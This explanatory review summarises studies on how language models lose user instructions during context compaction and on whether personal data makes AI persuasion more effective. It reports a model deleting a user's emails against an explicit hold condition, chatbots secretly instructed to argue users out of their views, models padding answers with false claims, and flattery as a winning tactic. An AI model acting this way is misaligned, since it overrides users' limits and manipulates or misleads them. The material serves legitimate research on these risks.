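Models can also keep using earlier messages after they stop being relevant. Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Continuity*, joined unrelated conversations together and asked ten models at each turn whether the user had changed the subject and which earlier messages were still relevant. After a change of subject, the right answer to the second question was always "none".

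In conversations made of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B still listed earlier messages as relevant at 88% of topic changes, while GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 almost never did. Personal chats were harder, with o3 making this mistake at 31% of topic changes and GPT-4o-mini at all of them. Most models were also worse at noticing topic changes that came later in the conversation.

The models are old by now, and the test didn't measure whether their mistakes led to worse answers. It also treated everything before a change of subject as irrelevant, although some instructions still apply. Someone who switches from headphones to hotels no longer needs the $50 limit, but may still want every answer as a list of three items.

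### What each remedy can lose

When a conversation approaches the context limit, many products have a model summarise it and continue from the summary, which is known as compaction. Summaries tend to preserve the goal of the task but often omit the user's conditions. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asked gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. The model deleted nothing before the summary in any of 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted emails afterwards, when the user sent a neutral message such as "continue".

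The summary left out the condition in 75 of the 100 sessions, and the model deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). It deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the condition (8%).

Across a larger set of tests, summaries kept only 17% of such conditions on average. Summaries of shorter conversations kept far more, about 90% in one set at 10,000 tokens. Summarising earlier might help, but it also means summarising more often. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave leading models long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth.

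Test scores can hide this loss. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scores barely changed with the number of summaries, because the models could reread their files to see what they had done. A user's instructions, however, often exist only in the conversation. In real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that the coding agent Codex warns users that long threads and repeated compaction can make it less accurate.

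**Restating conditions.** Gamage found that repeating the prohibitions restored compliance if it was done early enough, though how early varied between models. In the email experiment, repeating the condition straight after the summary reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. That is a large improvement, but still not reliable enough to protect an inbox. The user also has to remember every condition that still applies, although a product could repeat them automatically.

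**Starting a new prompt.** Du and colleagues had a model recite the relevant text, then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of filler in the original prompt, this raised a small Mistral model's accuracy on maths problems from 36% to 67%. Accuracy also rose by 6 points without filler, so a little of the gain came from something other than the shorter prompt. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on a different test. The model can't use anything it leaves out of the recitation, and small models that recited badly did worse than when they answered directly.

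Xia and colleagues tried a kind of fresh start that uses more computation. They ran eight separate searches for each question, discarded those in which the model ended up unsure or gave up, and took the most common remaining answer. Qwen3.5's average accuracy was 69%, compared with 54% for single searches.

A product can copy lasting instructions into a list that the model reads before every answer. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model. The model scored 5.76 out of 10 for following instructions when it had the full conversation. When software supplied only earlier messages that resembled the current question, the score fell to 1.95, because a rule such as "begin every answer with the letter O" doesn't resemble any question. Adding the list raised the score to 8.18.

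Wang and colleagues added a similar store to their summaries. It kept more than 90% of the conditions, and models complied with 93% to 96% of them in multiple-choice tests. This is the best result for preserving instructions of any remedy here, but the puzzles with a running list of conditions show that a model can still break a requirement when it has the full list.

A store also depends on recognising which messages contain lasting instructions. The small model that Hong and colleagues used for this missed about one in ten of these, and 38% of the messages it selected weren't lasting instructions. In their tests, missing an instruction was much more harmful than storing an unnecessary message.

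Instructions that a user later replaces are a harder problem, because this store only adds entries. If a user sets a limit of $50 and later raises it to $80, both limits stay in the store. The software would have to remove the old entry, as it would with outdated preferences in a user's stored memories.

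## Whether knowing the user makes answers more persuasive

A wrong answer does harm only if someone believes it. If a model gets a share $e$ of questions wrong and users believe a share $b$ of those wrong answers, it misleads them on a share

$$m=e\times b$$

of all questions. Stored information about a user can raise $e$, as when a note about a trip in 2023 leads a model to repeat Brazil's old visa rule. If it also raised $b$, the two effects would multiply. A model that is wrong 10% of the time and believed half the time misleads users on 5% of questions. At 15% and 60%, the figure is 9%.

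Knowledge of the user is only one thing that could make an answer convincing. Suppose a chatbot tells the traveller in Chicago that she needs no visa. It could mention her daughter or an earlier trip, which requires personal data. It could also add dates, agreements and airport procedures, true or not, or state the rule confidently in a well-written paragraph, neither of which requires knowing anything about her.

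### Debates against GPT-4

For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) recruited 900 Americans for ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear uniforms. Each person argued for a randomly chosen side, against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before the debate and immediately after it.

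The table shows how the odds of agreeing more with the opponent's side changed, compared with debates against a human who had no personal data.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| Human with personal data | −16% | −42% to +23% |

The first figure means that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive ($1.81/2.81\approx 0.64$).

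It does not measure the value of the data, although *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as the gain over a persuader without personal data. The comparison is with human debaters, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. To separate them, we have to compare the two GPT-4 conditions:

$$\frac{1.812}{1.219}\approx 1.49$$

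Personal data therefore raised the odds by about 49%. The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04). In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) corrected a calculation error, which raised the P value to 0.07. The 95% interval runs from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase, so the result is compatible with either a large benefit from personal data or none.

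In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants on average moved towards the side they had been told to defend in the debate. The study did not follow them up, so it can't show whether any change lasted.

### Political conversations with 77,000 people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three much larger experiments. In total, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

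The researchers tried three ways of using personal data: putting the person's initial opinion and reasons into the prompt, fine-tuning models on conversations that included such data, and training a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. No method added more than one point in any experiment. The table compares their average effect with the effects of other changes.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points out of 100 |
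|---|---|
| Using personal data | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computation in pretraining | 1.59 |
| A prompt that asks for facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (Llama models) | 2.32 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the researchers attribute the last difference to later training.

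The prompt that asked for facts raised the total effect of a conversation from 8.3 to 10.6 points, more than prompts for storytelling or for appeals to the person's moral values did. Across the prompts, each additional claim that a fact-checker could verify was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. By that estimate, personal data added about as much persuasion as one or two extra claims.

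The role of facts is less certain than the role of the prompt, because the researchers assigned the prompts at random but not the number of claims. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) analysed 4,790 other conversations and found no link between explicit sources or numbers and larger changes of opinion. Calls to action, such as asking the person to sign a petition, were strongly linked to larger changes.

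A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the immediate persuasive effect. This figure is for the conversations as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the small extra effect of personal data lasted too.

### Why the results differ

Both studies are consistent with a small benefit from personal data, so they conflict less than their headline figures suggest. The larger study found a slight benefit, and the corrected debate results no longer establish that personal data helps GPT-4.

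The formats may also have mattered. In the debates, GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each stage. With so little room, choosing an argument that suits the person could help more than giving many facts. In the British conversations, a model could make 25 claims and learn about the person from their replies, so having data about them in advance might add little. Neither study tested these explanations.

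Poor data is less likely to explain the small effect in the British study. Its models received people's starting opinions and their reasons for them, which should help more in an argument than age or employment status. Some versions also used nine demographic and political details.

Smaller trials have had mixed results. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, tested 1,788 people and found that ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they matched the reader's psychological profile. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Tailored to you* that the outcomes included how persuasive the messages seemed, as well as measures such as willingness to pay. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) shows why the difference between impressions and behaviour matters. In its experiments on charitable giving, changing an agent's emotional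 language and apparent personality altered people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations.

In *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025), 33 people debated GPT-4o-mini. They moved toward the model's position in 43% of debates when it had a plain prompt, 34% when it had personal data, and 51% when it combined personal data with invented statistics. The margin of error on each figure is about 17 percentage points, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. The combined version also used three agents to produce each reply, which alone may have made it more persuasive.

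The available meta-analysis can't settle whether knowing the user makes answers more persuasive. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. Only one of its 12 comparisons involved personal data, and it came from the debates by Salvi and colleagues.

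### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

Most of these experiments involve a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. A product with user memory can collect information about someone over months, and the person may come to trust it in that time. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer to that situation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. Participants who already used another chatbot could import a summary of their preferences from it.

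For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A second group used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to 1 percentage point for the secret instructions and 21 for the open conversation.

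The secret persuasion had few opportunities to work. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about the economy, 40% of the group never had a conversation that touched on basic income. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, the average effect on them would still be only about 0.06 standard deviations ($0.034/0.60$). A passing remark in two or three conversations is also much weaker than a whole conversation on the subject.

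All the groups used the same familiar chatbot, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the user. It does show that familiarity and personal preferences weren't enough to make passing remarks very persuasive. But the lack of opportunity doesn't protect someone who asks a direct question. The traveller in Chicago asks about visas herself, so she will see any wrong answer the chatbot gives.

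### More claims and more false ones

The changes that made models most persuasive in the British experiments also tended to make them less accurate. A language model with web search, whose ratings largely agreed with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims accurate overall. With the prompt for facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10 with other prompts, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. It therefore made roughly ten false claims per conversation instead of two.

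Training had similar effects. The newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. Using a second model to pick the most persuasive replies lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

This pattern could mean that false claims are more persuasive, or that models make more mistakes when pushed to produce more facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. When they told Llama 3.1 405B to use invented information, the share of false claims rose but persuasion did not. Across all conditions, making more false claims was not associated with greater persuasion after they accounted for the total number of claims.

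But the experiment with invented information raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it could have missed a modest effect on persuasion. Fine-tuning the Llama models on earlier persuasive conversations provides better evidence that accuracy and persuasion can change separately. It raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points and left persuasion almost unchanged.

If the second explanation is right, the false claims are largely confabulations, because a prompt that demands evidence makes it hard for a model to abstain. A user who asks for a thorough answer with plenty of supporting facts could cause the same problem, even without wanting to be persuaded.

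### How well people judge an answer

Readers who don't know a subject are only slightly better than chance at spotting wrong answers about it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans three older models' answers to exam and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

The researchers scored these judgements by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. With the models' normal explanations, people scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same answers, so the models had useful information about their errors that was missing from the text.

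In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Some replies had no explanation and gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long ones. But longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average score on this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The models had chosen their answers before writing the explanations, so the extra text made the answers more convincing but not more accurate.

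Newer work suggests that good presentation still misleads people. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), a study of answers based on retrieved documents, many participants trusted the worse of two answers because it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on.

A model's track record doesn't help much either, unless people find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a model. Depending on the condition, the model argued for the right answer or the wrong one in the first four conversations. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often models with each kind of record persuaded people.

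| | Model that had been right | Model that had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the second row was not statistically reliable, so it shows that people couldn't tell the two models apart, not that they prefer bad advice. The questions were deliberately hard, and people in a separate test got only 47% of them right when choosing between two options. Travellers who ask about Brazil's visa rules are also unlikely to know the answer already.

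Jones and colleagues also found that conversations persuaded people more than a bare statement of the model's answer. Of the strategies they identified in the conversations, flattery was most strongly linked to success. Flattery is another way for a model to appeal to someone without knowing anything about them.

### Showing doubt and showing sources

In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people were less confident in an answer when it included "I am not sure" than when it included "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when it included "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

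But the participants' own answers to the exam questions didn't improve. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the person knows a better one or can look it up, and the participants mostly lacked the specialist knowledge.

Telling people why an AI system is uncertain may have no more effect than telling them that it is. In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants were less confident in their decisions when the system's certainty was low. Explaining why the system was uncertain made no difference to their confidence or to how much they said they relied on the system. With that explanation, their average confidence on a seven-point scale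 was 5.80 when the advice was right and 5.76 when it was wrong.

Sources seem more useful, because they give the reader something to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though broken links or worthless pages would presumably not help, according to the paper. In the study by Łajewska and Balog, naming sources raised trust more than any other kind of explanation, but only for factual and technical questions. That added trust is a benefit when the source is sound. But if an answer cites a real but outdated page on Brazilian visas, readers who don't check the date could find it more convincing even though it is no more correct.

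### Direct tests of personalised false answers

There is very little direct evidence on whether people believe a false answer more often when a model has tailored it to them. The political experiments measured opinions, which have no right answer, and most studies of how people judge answers did not use personal data.

The closest test is by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They had 992 people talk to a model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model had no personal information about people in one group, summaries of the earlier conversations in another, and a summary of a long survey about the person in a third. After the last session, participants had to suggest unusual uses for a household object, with help from an AI. Participants believed part of their bonus depended on giving plausible suggestions, but some of the AI's ideas were impossible.

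People who had used a personalised model did not accept significantly more of the impossible ideas. Those whose model remembered earlier conversations accepted an average of about 0.5 more plausible ideas than the control group. This difference may be due to chance, because the analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the study's many comparisons.

Personalisation also made people less willing to take the model's advice at first, with both personalised groups reporting after the first session that they followed it less than the control group did. One of these models had no memories to use at that point, only instructions to personalise its replies, so the instructions themselves may have put people off.

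The test measured whether days of personal conversation make people generally less critical of a model. The false suggestions were about household objects, so they had little to do with what the model had learned about the user. A false answer that fits what someone remembers could be harder to reject.

Sun and colleagues tested tailored answers to factual questions, using small language models instead of people as the learners. The learners questioned a larger model and then answered from what it told them. Their accuracy was 10.5% lower on average when the larger model used a personal history. Personalisation had already made the larger model less accurate, so the learners may simply have received more wrong answers. The result doesn't show that they found those answers more convincing, let alone that people would.

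A direct test would give people true and false answers to factual questions, each in a generic and a personalised version. All the versions would need the same length, number of claims and degree of confidence, so that only the personal details differed. The researchers could then see which answers people accepted and which they checked. Some of the false answers should include a true detail that the person can confirm, such as "your passport is enough, as it was on your trip in 2023". A traveller who remembers the trip might take her memory as evidence that the rule still applies.
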